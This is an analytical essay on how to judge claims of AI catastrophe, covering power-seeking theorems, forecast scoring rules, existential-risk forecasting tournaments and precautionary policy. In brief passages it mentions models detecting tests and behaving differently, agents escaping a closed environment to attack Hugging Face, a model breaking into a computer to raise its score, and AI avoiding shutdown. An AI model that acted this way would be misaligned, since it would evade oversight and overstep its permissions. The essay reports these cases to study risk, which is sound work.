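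The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, studied agents with randomly chosen desires. He found that they had some tendency to prefer choices that leave more options open, but thought this tendency too weak to make catastrophe the default. Thorstad argued in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* that results of this kind don't establish that AI systems would disempower humanity. An agent that prefers to keep its options open is still far from one that would disempower everyone else. Turner later worried that his paper had misled people into thinking they could learn much about trained systems by studying perfect agents.

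The theorems also leave out most of what Kovarik and colleagues ask for. Because the theorems don't model people, they can't show that seeking power would harm anyone. They do refute the claim that only an AI with a survival instinct would have a reason to avoid being switched off.

### Which precedent AI resembles

AI has no good equivalent of the calculation about burning air. Physicists knew what energy was, how to measure it, and that no bomb could violate its conservation. Nobody has found a quantity that limits what an AI can do in the same way. The amount of computing power an AI uses doesn't set such a limit, because developers keep getting more ability out of the same amount.

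The survival of old white dwarfs under cosmic-ray bombardment is evidence that particle colliders are safe, but nature provides no comparable evidence about AI. Some people point out that humans have wiped out many less intelligent species, which is a reason to take the danger seriously. But those species did not design us or choose how to train us, and humans are a single case.

Laboratory models of misalignment resemble the polyoma experiment, since researchers deliberately make something with a feared property and study it under containment. The comparison fails in two ways. First, unlike a bacterium, an AI model may detect that it is in a laboratory and behave differently, and its successors may be much better at escaping within a year. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped an environment that OpenAI meant to be closed. Second, the biologists chose a virus about as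 infectious as they could find, so that milder ones would probably be safer, whereas AI researchers can't yet test the future models that people fear most.

The closest precedent for testing claims about AI risk is nuclear winter. With AI, too, people can study small, real examples of the feared behaviour, and both sides can read too much into them. An optimist who points out that today's models have misbehaved without causing a catastrophe may be repeating the mistake of people who saw the smoke over Kuwait and concluded that burning cities would not disrupt the climate, while a pessimist who expects every such incident to grow into a disaster may be repeating Sagan's mistake about the same fires. Climate scientists made progress by asking which step in the theory a particular fire could test. Similarly, when a model breaks into a computer to improve its score, the incident may test whether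 AI systems will seize resources they don't need, but it is weak evidence about whether they could keep those resources against determined opposition.

Climate scientists know the laws that govern both 6,000 tonnes of soot and 5 million tonnes, though they argue about how much soot there would be. AI researchers have less to go on when they extrapolate, because nobody knows the laws that connect today's models to a superintelligence.

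The flawed-argument formula applies whichever substitute researchers choose. To use invented numbers throughout, suppose a company argues that its new model has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. If the argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe is 1% if it is, the total risk is about one in a thousand, a hundred times the company's figure. A 10% chance of a flaw is much higher than Ord and colleagues assumed for physics, but Anthropic admitted in 2026 that its checks before release had missed severe misalignment. Making the company's original estimate ten times smaller would barely change the total. Letting outsiders look for the flaw, or finding a second argument that doesn't depend on the same tests, would help far more.

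## Scoring probability estimates of AI catastrophe

The company's figure of one in 100,000 was invented, but many people publish real estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. We can check a meteorologist's forecasts of a 70% chance of rain by counting how often it rains on the days she makes them. We can't count AI catastrophes this way, so we need another way to judge whose estimates to trust.

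### How a forecast becomes a test

To test a forecast we need a question with a date and a clear way to decide the answer, a probability, and a scoring rule that compares the probability with what happened. The two most common rules are

Brier score = (*p* − outcome)²

logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

where *p* is the forecast, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Both are penalties, so lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 under the Brier rule and 0.69 under the logarithmic rule.

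In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, recounts how the site's combined forecast changed before the invasion on 24 February 2022:

| Date | Forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 December | 34% | 0.44 | 1.08 |
| 28 January | 45% | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 11 February | 70% | 0.09 | 0.36 |

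Both rules reward honesty. If the true probability is *q* and a forecaster says *p*, her average Brier score will be

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

She can't change the first term, which comes from luck, but she can make the second term zero by saying *q*. The rules differ most at the extremes. If she says 0% and the event happens, her Brier score is 1, but her logarithmic score is infinite.

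We can learn little from a single score, because unlikely things sometimes happen and 34% may have been a sensible forecast in December. Over hundreds of questions, luck matters less, and we can check whether events that a forecaster gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues that this is why nobody can correct an estimate of AI extinction. No outcome would show that an estimate of 30% was wrong, but an outcome can be stronger evidence against a more extreme estimate. Suppose one person gives extinction by 2035 a probability of 95% and another gives it 5%. If we are still here in 2036, the odds shift towards the second person's view by a factor of 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. If their estimates were 10% and 1%, our survival would shift the odds by a factor of only 0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1. Many people who argue about AI risk disagree about numbers in this lower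 range.

### No cases, no theory and no record

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways a forecaster could persuade a sceptic to accept a probability. She could count similar cases, calculate from a theory, or point to her record on other questions. They argue that all three fail for human extinction from AI.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Choosing a reference class always takes some judgement. No country had ever left the euro when people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would, but forecasters could look at other failed negotiations or at countries that had left international agreements. For AI, people have suggested using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution or accidents that killed many people as the reference class. Narayanan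 and Kapoor think we can't use any of these to predict whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that threatened humanity, but astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls with size. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how much dust a large impact would throw up. Some AI forecasters have tried something similar by assuming that AGI will need about as much computation as a human brain. This assumption is much less well supported than the physics of asteroids, and it can't be used to estimate whether people would lose control of AGI.

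Without cases or a theory, we might still trust someone who has often been right. But a person who predicts elections well doesn't become credible when she announces that aliens will land next year. We would also have to wait decades for the answer, and extinction would leave nobody to score it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the published probabilities are guesses. (They also have a political objection to using them, but it doesn't affect whether the guesses are accurate.)

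Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the guesses are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and many forecasters belong to communities that already worry about existential risk. These suspicions are reasonable, though Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons why people might guess too low.

### Can we detect someone who exaggerates small risks?

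Narayanan and Kapoor also argue mathematically that if a forecaster systematically overestimates very small risks, nobody can detect it. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that he never goes below 1%. They say that for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better score, it would take about a hundred million questions under the logarithmic rule and about a trillion under the Brier rule.

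They left the constants out of their calculation, so we should redo it. Write ε for G's minimum of 1%. The two forecasters differ only when the true probability *q* is below ε. By the formula above, G's average extra Brier penalty on such a question is (ε − *q*)², so F's average advantage over all questions is

*d* = ∫₀^ε (ε − *q*)² d*q* = ε³/3 ≈ 0.00000033.

Under the logarithmic rule, G's average extra penalty is

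*q* ln(*q*/ε) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − ε)).

When we integrate this from 0 to ε, the first part gives −ε²/4 and the second gives about ε²/2, so *d* is about ε²/4, or 0.000025.

Luck easily hides such small advantages. The variance of a single score, *V*, is 0.25 under the logarithmic rule and 0.039 under the Brier rule. If F and G each answer *N* different questions, the difference between their average scores has a standard deviation of √(2*V*/*N*). F has a 95% chance of being ahead when *d* is 1.645 times as large as this, so

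*N* = 2 × 1.645² × *V* / *d*².

This gives about 2 billion questions under the logarithmic rule and 2 trillion under the Brier rule, which is even worse than Narayanan and Kapoor said.

But there is no good reason to give F and G different questions. If they answer the same ones, they get identical scores on 99% of them, and most of the luck cancels out. What matters now is the variance of the difference between their scores on the same question, *W*, and the formula becomes

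*N* = 1.645² × *W* / *d*².

| | Logarithmic rule | Brier rule |
|---|---|---|
| F's average advantage, *d* | ε²/4 | ε³/3 |
| Variance of one score, *V* | 0.25 | 0.039 |
| Variance of the difference on a shared question, *W* | about ε²/4 | about ε⁴/3 |
| Questions needed if they answer different ones | 2.2 billion | 1.9 trillion |
| Questions needed if they answer the same ones | 108,000 | 81,000 |

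So about 100,000 questions are enough to tell F from G under either rule. Only about 1,000 of these have a true probability below 1%, and the other 99,000 don't help. F expects about five of the 1,000 unlikely events to happen, while G expects ten. About 1,000 questions could therefore be enough in a tournament limited to unlikely events.

Someone who exaggerates wildly is even easier to catch. Suppose he gives a 1% probability to each of 300 events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, but by his own estimates there was only a 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5% chance of that.

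AI models could answer 100,000 questions, which few people would do. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) compared models with people on 464 Metaculus questions. The best models had better Brier scores than the crowd but did significantly worse than a group of experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that models have likely caught up with the best human forecasters since then. It should now be practical to measure how well AI forecasters, at least, predict rare events.

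That still wouldn't measure anyone's skill at predicting AI catastrophe. The calculation assumes that a forecaster who exaggerates does so on every kind of question. Someone could be excellent at judging the risk of earthquakes and bank failures and still be wrong about AI by a factor of a thousand, and we don't have 300 separate cases of possible AI extinction to check. The events also have to be largely independent. A hundred questions about the consequences of the same war are closer to one independent question than to a hundred. Smaller probabilities also require more questions. Ruling out a probability of one in 100,000 when the true probability is one in a million takes about 300,000 questions. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody's skill at predicting AI extinction has been measured, but the reason is the lack of similar cases, not a weakness in the scoring rules.

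They also argue that a forecaster with a wide range of estimates should rationally report the higher end, because the logarithmic rule penalizes underestimates so harshly. Suppose she thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million. Her best answer is the average, about 0.5%, which is near the top of her range. But this doesn't exaggerate the risk, because if she faced 1,000 separate risks like this, she should expect about five of the disasters to happen.

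### Why forecasters want numbers anyway

Hickman, who worked at Metaculus when she wrote her reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, thinks it is better to express probabilities in numbers than in words. Twenty-three NATO officers differed widely in what they understood by phrases such as "very unlikely". She adds that forecasts are useful even for events without a clear reference class, because we can watch the forecasts change as news comes in.

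Hickman imagines that you put the risk of AI catastrophe at one in a million and she puts it at 10%. You would both worry more if AI helped someone shut down the American power grid for a day. You think such an attack has a 1% chance of happening, and she thinks it has an 80% chance. If it happened, your estimate of the risk of catastrophe might rise to one in a thousand and hers to 10.2%.

The numbers in Hickman's example are inconsistent. Someone who gives the attack a 1% chance, and would raise the risk of catastrophe to one in a thousand if it happened, must already put the risk at no less than 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. The example puts it at one in a million. The mistake supports Hickman's case for numbers, since nobody could have found it if she had written that the person was "barely worried" and would become "much more worried". Scoring can also begin long before any catastrophe,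 since we can find out whether the attack happens.

Ezra Karger, who helped organise the tournament described below, compares forecasts of existential risk to forecasts of inflation, which economists have collected regularly since the 1960s. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he argues that policy disagreements are harder to discuss without a reference set of probabilities. The comparison is fair for record-keeping, but inflation forecasts are easier to check because governments publish inflation figures every month, which has given economists hundreds of chances to learn how wrong their forecasts are.

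A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that uncertainty about existential risk also applies to their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can know whether a policy would raise or lower it.

Another reader questioned what the probabilities mean. When astronomers estimate the risk from an asteroid, they can leave out any attempt to deflect it. But AI exists only because people build it, and making it do what people want is part of building a good product, so there is no natural way to define what the risk would be without precautions. Two forecasters may both say 1%, one because she thinks the danger is small and the other because she thinks it is large but expects a huge effort to prevent it.

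*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes replacing the single probability with two numbers, "belief" and "plausibility". If you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you might say that the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But you have evidence for a star on only one of the six faces, so your belief is 1/6. You know that two faces are blank, so up to four could have a star, and the plausibility is 4/6. The gap between the two numbers reflects your ignorance about the three faces you haven't seen.

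Two people who both say 25% for AI extinction may differ greatly in how much evidence they have. One has a lot of evidence and thinks a quarter of it points to extinction. The other has almost no evidence, with a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%. Lohn is right that a government should want to know which of them it is listening to. Giving the range is a more honest way for the second person to report what they know than saying 25%, but it makes it harder to test whether they are right. The range is so wide that hardly anything could count against it, and neither scoring rule can be applied to it directly.

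### A tournament about the end of the world

The most careful attempt to collect such probabilities was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of forecasting questions that are settled within about two years. They made forecasts, discussed them in teams and wrote down their reasons. The organisers paid bonuses for accuracy and for persuasive arguments.

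Hadshar, who summarised the results on AI for the institute, gives these medians:

| What AI might cause | Who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The death of more than 10% of people within five years | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
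| | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Estimates varied widely around the median in each group. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more. The superforecasters still thought AI was much more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction by 2100. In a survey after the tournament, they put the risk at 1% if AGI arrived by 2070, more than four times what the same people had estimated without that condition.

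The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so they asked participants to predict one another's forecasts and rewarded those who came closest. In both groups, the better predictors gave lower estimates of the risk. The median estimate for extinction was 0.088% among the best fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the best fifth of experts, a group of only five people. This is weak evidence that better forecasters worry less about AI, because skill at predicting other people's forecasts may not carry over to predicting what AI will do. The superforecasters did better than the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar notes that they are a small social group who have often discussed forecasts together.

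The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* says that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if everyone had been carefully weighing evidence as Bayes' rule requires. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when they can't be embarrassed by being proved wrong. Consistent with this, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried others were.

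Some participants had more mundane explanations for the failure to agree. One recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Others blamed the written-comment format, or the fact that about half of the experts dropped out. So the failure may have been due as much to the tournament itself as to the evidence.

The wording of a question can also greatly change the estimates. When the institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction, such as "1 in 1,000", their estimates were about a million times lower than when it asked for percentages. One of its employees expected experts and superforecasters to be much less affected, but an effect even a thousandth as large would lower an estimate of 3% to 0.003%.

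### The first scores

By 2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI results that actually occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
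| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The experts had given each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. It would be a mistake to multiply the four ratios together, which would favor the experts' view by a factor of about 65. All four results came largely from the rapid improvement of language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

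Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, but the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Perhaps the experts expected every technology to improve quickly, which would explain both their better forecasts on AI and their larger error on hydrogen.

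Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters didn't beat simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of current trends. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical participant's by about one standard deviation, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

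Hickman suggested that we should trust people less about AI if its progress keeps surprising them. By that standard, the results on the AI questions favour the experts over the superforecasters, which undermines Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to prefer the superforecasters' estimates if we must use anyone's. But when the Forecasting Research Institute compared each person's accuracy on the settled questions with their estimates of long-term risk, it found correlations close to zero, so the worriers and the sceptics were about equally accurate.

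This is a weak test, because many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI and some were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A forecaster can also be right about the speed of AI progress and wrong about its danger. More of the questions will be settled in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

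### Looking for a question that would bring the two sides together

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with a smaller group of 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31. Their main job was to find "cruxes", questions that should be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about an existential catastrophe by 2100.

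The sceptics' median estimate of that catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, but not necessarily because of the sceptics. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to reduce the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

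The effect is small partly for a mathematical reason. Suppose both sides think an event has a 50% chance of happening. A worried person who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% would go up to 30% if the event happened and down to 10% if it didn't. A sceptic at 1% would go to 1.5% or 0.5%. The gap between them, now 19 points, would become 28.5 or 9.5, which still average 19. Each person's average future estimate has to equal their present one, so if they agree about how likely the event is, they can't expect the answer to bring them closer. A good crux therefore needs a disagreement about the next few years, and in the tournament the two sides had often agreed about those.

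Measuring the effect in percentage points may also understate it. If a sceptic's estimate rose from 0.12% to 1.2%, the gap would shrink by only about one point, even though she would now think catastrophe ten times as likely.

The worried participants' best questions were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics wanted to see whether AI would help create lethal technologies or do harm in pursuit of power. The sceptics usually found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said they would respond to demonstrations. The break-ins of 2026 are the kind of evidence they had in mind, although a break-in alone doesn't show that an AI can copy itself or avoid being shut down.

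Both groups found it informative to learn whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a change of mind among people the participants trust would suggest important new evidence. It could also be because participants tend to adopt their friends' opinions.

The organisers judged that the two sides could summarise each other's arguments well. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary of the worried group's position left out the first point in that group's own summary, which was that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

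The two groups agreed surprisingly often about the longer term. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad within the next thousand years. The typical worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the typical sceptic by 2450. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how fast things will happen, which people can check sooner than whether AI will eventually cause a disaster.

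### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the results of a survey from April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

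To count as AGI here, an AI system must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. This definition is much clearer than most, but panel members are still predicting their own future opinions.

In the summer of 2025, the panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity is at 8 and agriculture is at 9. Nine months later, the experts' average rating had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters started lower and moved further, as we would expect if they had been underestimating AI.

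They may still be. The panel also used METR's time horizons to predict the longest software task that any model would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

None of these questions is about catastrophe, but other recent surveys ask about it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked the same panel about an AI disaster that kills more than 10% of people. It also asked about a smaller disaster and about whether a major government will restrict the release of an AI model, which should be easier to score. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk, and they judged that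 18 had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years.

This estimate uses a different definition of "catastrophic", so it is not directly comparable with the tournament's much lower 0.35% for 2030. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), the term covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so a cyberattack could qualify on financial losses alone.

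The low threshold makes the forecast less frightening but much easier to test. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one such catastrophe by the middle of 2031 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%. They aren't independent, since faster progress in AI would make many of them worse together, so the chance implied by the survey is probably lower. Even so, five years without any of these catastrophes would count against the panel's estimates.

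## Acting on claims that have not been tested

By 2031 we will know how well those experts predicted the next five years. Governments and companies have to decide what to do about AI before then, and doing nothing could also turn out to be the wrong decision.

How much evidence we need depends on what we want to do with it. The philosopher Heather Douglas, whom Price (2023) quotes in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, compares an emergency room with a criminal court. Both have to act on uncertain evidence, but they try to avoid opposite mistakes. Doctors treat many people for heart attacks they aren't having, because sending home someone who is having one could kill them. A court lets some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse.

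Similarly, a claim about AI can deserve study long before anyone should believe it, and people can sensibly take precautions against something they don't expect to happen. In money terms, a precaution is worth its cost if

*p* > *C* / (*r* × *H*),

where *p* is the probability of the disaster, *H* is the harm it would do, *C* is the cost of the precaution, and *r* is the share of the risk that the precaution removes.

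Suppose a disaster would do $100 trillion of harm, roughly a year of the world's output. (All these numbers are invented.) A research programme that costs $100 million and removes 1% of the risk is worth paying for if the chance of disaster is above 0.01%. A halt to AI development that costs $5 trillion and removes half the risk is worth paying for only if the chance is above 10%. We would want a probability well over 50% before believing that the disaster will happen.

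The answer depends heavily on *H*, the size of the harm. If the disaster is extinction, and we count all the future people who might otherwise have lived, the harm could be a thousand times greater, and the halt would be worth it at any probability above 0.01%. The formula also leaves out who bears the burden of the precaution and whether they agreed to it.

### Reasons the public can examine

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that a government that acts on a forecast owes people an explanation of it, unlike someone who offers odds on a horse race. They hold that a democratic state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

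Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a rule against releasing open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. The rule would mainly hurt the people and companies that benefit from open models, and the government would have to tell them why it was needed. If the only reason is a forecaster's guess, they could fairly reject it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that those who want restrictions must provide the evidence for them.

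They also warn against reasoning like Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal hell outweighs anything we give up by believing. If extinction counts as an almost unlimited loss, preventing it always comes first, however weak the evidence. They prefer policies that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". Fixing security flaws in hospital computers is one such policy, because criminals attack hospitals anyway.

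Governments may also need to make sure that their policies would help if the risk from AI is high. Better hospital security would be useful in that case too, but it might be far too little.

The argument about legitimacy also overlooks that a government that lets companies build a dangerous technology exposes people to a risk that many of them reasonably reject. People who live beside a planned chemical plant don't have to prove that it will explode, because the owner has to show that it is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that chemical plants have exploded before, so the regulator can give reasons that anyone can check. But if neither the regulator nor the company can tell how dangerous a technology is, that is also a reason the public can examine. It is a fairly good reason to require tests, though a weak one for a ban.

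### Big bang, low bar

In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and deal with the harm AI was already doing. Price, a philosopher who was academic director of two Cambridge centres that study AI and existential risk, objected that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He proposed the slogan "big bang, low bar" for this principle and wanted it to be as familiar as "correlation is not causation".

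He illustrates it with the space shuttle Challenger. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, a NASA contractor, argued for hours that freezing weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail. They had warned of a catastrophe six months earlier. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay, but NASA officials objected, and one asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. The managers then overruled their engineers. The shuttle exploded after launch, killing all seven people on board.

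NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped to investigate the accident, found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. (NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.)

Price concludes that people who raise an alarm don't have to prove that a disaster is coming, while those who want to dismiss it need an extremely good case. He suggests the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, which he puts at about one in ten million, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI. This limit is hard to apply because airlines can count accidents per flight, but nobody has said whether the limit for AI is per model, per year or for all time. Nobody can show that a powerful model is that safe either, so requiring such proof before building one would amount to a ban. The limit makes more sense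 as a threshold for deciding which risks deserve attention.

The Thiokol engineers also wanted NASA only to wait for warmer weather, and a precaution that small is worth taking even against an unlikely disaster. Their story therefore supports funding research on AI risk much better than it supports halting AI development. Price himself points out that the engineers had designed the system they were worried about, whereas nobody has yet designed an AGI.

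Critics object that any wild claim would meet such a low standard if the disaster in it were big enough. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary stranger who threatens to use magic to torture trillions of people unless you hand over your wallet. Price accepts that the objection is reasonable, but answers that we have to rely on experts to tell us which claims are serious, and that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

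His point about probabilities doesn't help much, since nobody has shown that those estimates are accurate, and the mugger could also say that his threat is 10% likely. The appeal to experts is better, although experts on AI disagree. A stronger answer is that the mugger offers nothing to check, whereas researchers have already tested parts of the argument about AI. If a wild claim does meet the standard, a short investigation should usually rule it out.

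Price disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor less than it seems. Price argues against dismissing the risk, while Narayanan and Kapoor argue against restricting people because of it. Someone could agree with both and support rules that require companies to find out how dangerous their models are.

### Rules that produce evidence

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and sixteen colleagues, including Narayanan, wrote that evidence of a risk should meet a high standard before governments commit to strong measures against it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard can keep that evidence from appearing.

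AI companies hold much of the evidence, and they don't have to share it. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Lawyers also advise companies to be careful about putting dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the documents in court. A government that waits for evidence before acting may therefore be waiting for documents that companies have good reason not to write.

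Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is the first kind of rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is the second. Lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to require the label now. Casper and colleagues list fifteen measures that would produce evidence about AI, such as registering the most advanced models, having outsiders assess them, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of these measures by February 2025, and Britain had adopted one.

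They also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who turned against the company: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison is a little unfair, because the tobacco industry was denying evidence that existed, while there is far less evidence that AI will take over. When a doctor urged the US Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without better evidence, the Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. The history of tobacco is a reason to ask who benefits from a delay, but some people who ask for more evidence do need it.

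Bommasani and a larger group, again including Narayanan, returned to the subject in July 2025 and agreed with much of this. They acknowledged the history of tobacco and fossil fuels, and argued that policy should speed up the production of evidence. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more about their safety practices, and monitor the harm models do after release. They also wanted legal protection for outside researchers, who often have to break a company's terms of service to test its safeguards. The main remaining difference was that Casper and colleagues would let governments require independent risk assessments.

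Collecting evidence first may take too long. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, favours laws on transparency now and stricter rules once there is evidence to support them. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objects that he also expects powerful AI within one or two years, and that governments rarely pass two rounds of laws that quickly. Cotra has a similar worry about the pace of science. The strength of the objection depends on whether Amodei's forecast is right.

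In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation that will work on these questions. They call advanced AI transformative, but expect its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations can change. They criticise both those who see slowing AI down as the main way to stay safe and those who want to keep existing institutions as they are. They think the most neglected defence is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm from AI whatever the models do.

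They also plan to test claims that AI will soon improve itself, so that they have early warning if it does. This is partly in line with Price's position, because they are investigating a claim they doubt. But resilience protects against some dangers better than others. Secure software would hinder a criminal or a rogue AI agent, but nobody knows how much it would help against a superintelligence.

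### Arguing the case before a board

Even after a good deal of research, science won't be able to answer some questions in time. Weinberg proposed handling them in three stages. Scientists first settle whatever they can by their usual methods. The two sides then argue about the remaining questions of fact before a board, which lets each side cross-examine the other's witnesses and reaches a decision. Elected politicians decide questions about what people value.

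He called the second stage adversary procedure and modeled it on the American system for licensing nuclear reactors. A company that wanted to build one had to satisfy a board that it could operate the reactor with reasonable assurance of public safety. Opponents could appear at the hearing and challenge the company's evidence.

Weinberg thought such hearings stay closer to the facts than ordinary politics, because people exaggerate less when they expect someone to question them. Hearings can also make experts admit what they don't know. In the dispute over low doses of radiation, neither side had been willing to say the question was unanswerable.

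He saw several faults in the procedure too:

- The company usually knows much more than its opponents. Weinberg thought the regulator's own staff could partly make up for this by examining each application closely beforehand.
- Lawyers are good at finding out whether a witness is honest, but not whether she is competent.
- Public pressure can force a decision before the science is finished. He feared this would happen with emergency cooling systems, which engineers were still testing.
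- An unlikely accident starts to seem plausible when people discuss it often enough. He thought this was why American reactors had one safety system on top of another.

He still considered the extra safety an advantage. Soviet engineers faced no such public debate, and until recently they had built pressurised water reactors without containment shells because they thought a serious accident was not credible. Fourteen years after he wrote this, a Soviet reactor of another design, which also lacked a full containment building, exploded at Chernobyl.

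A board for AI could hear a company's case that its new model is safe, and let opponents ask whether the model had detected that it was being tested. The company's advantage would be even greater than in Weinberg's day, because it owns the model and most of the records. Opponents would need access to both, and enough money and time to run their own tests. The board would also have to work quickly, since the company would have replaced the model by the end of a year-long hearing.

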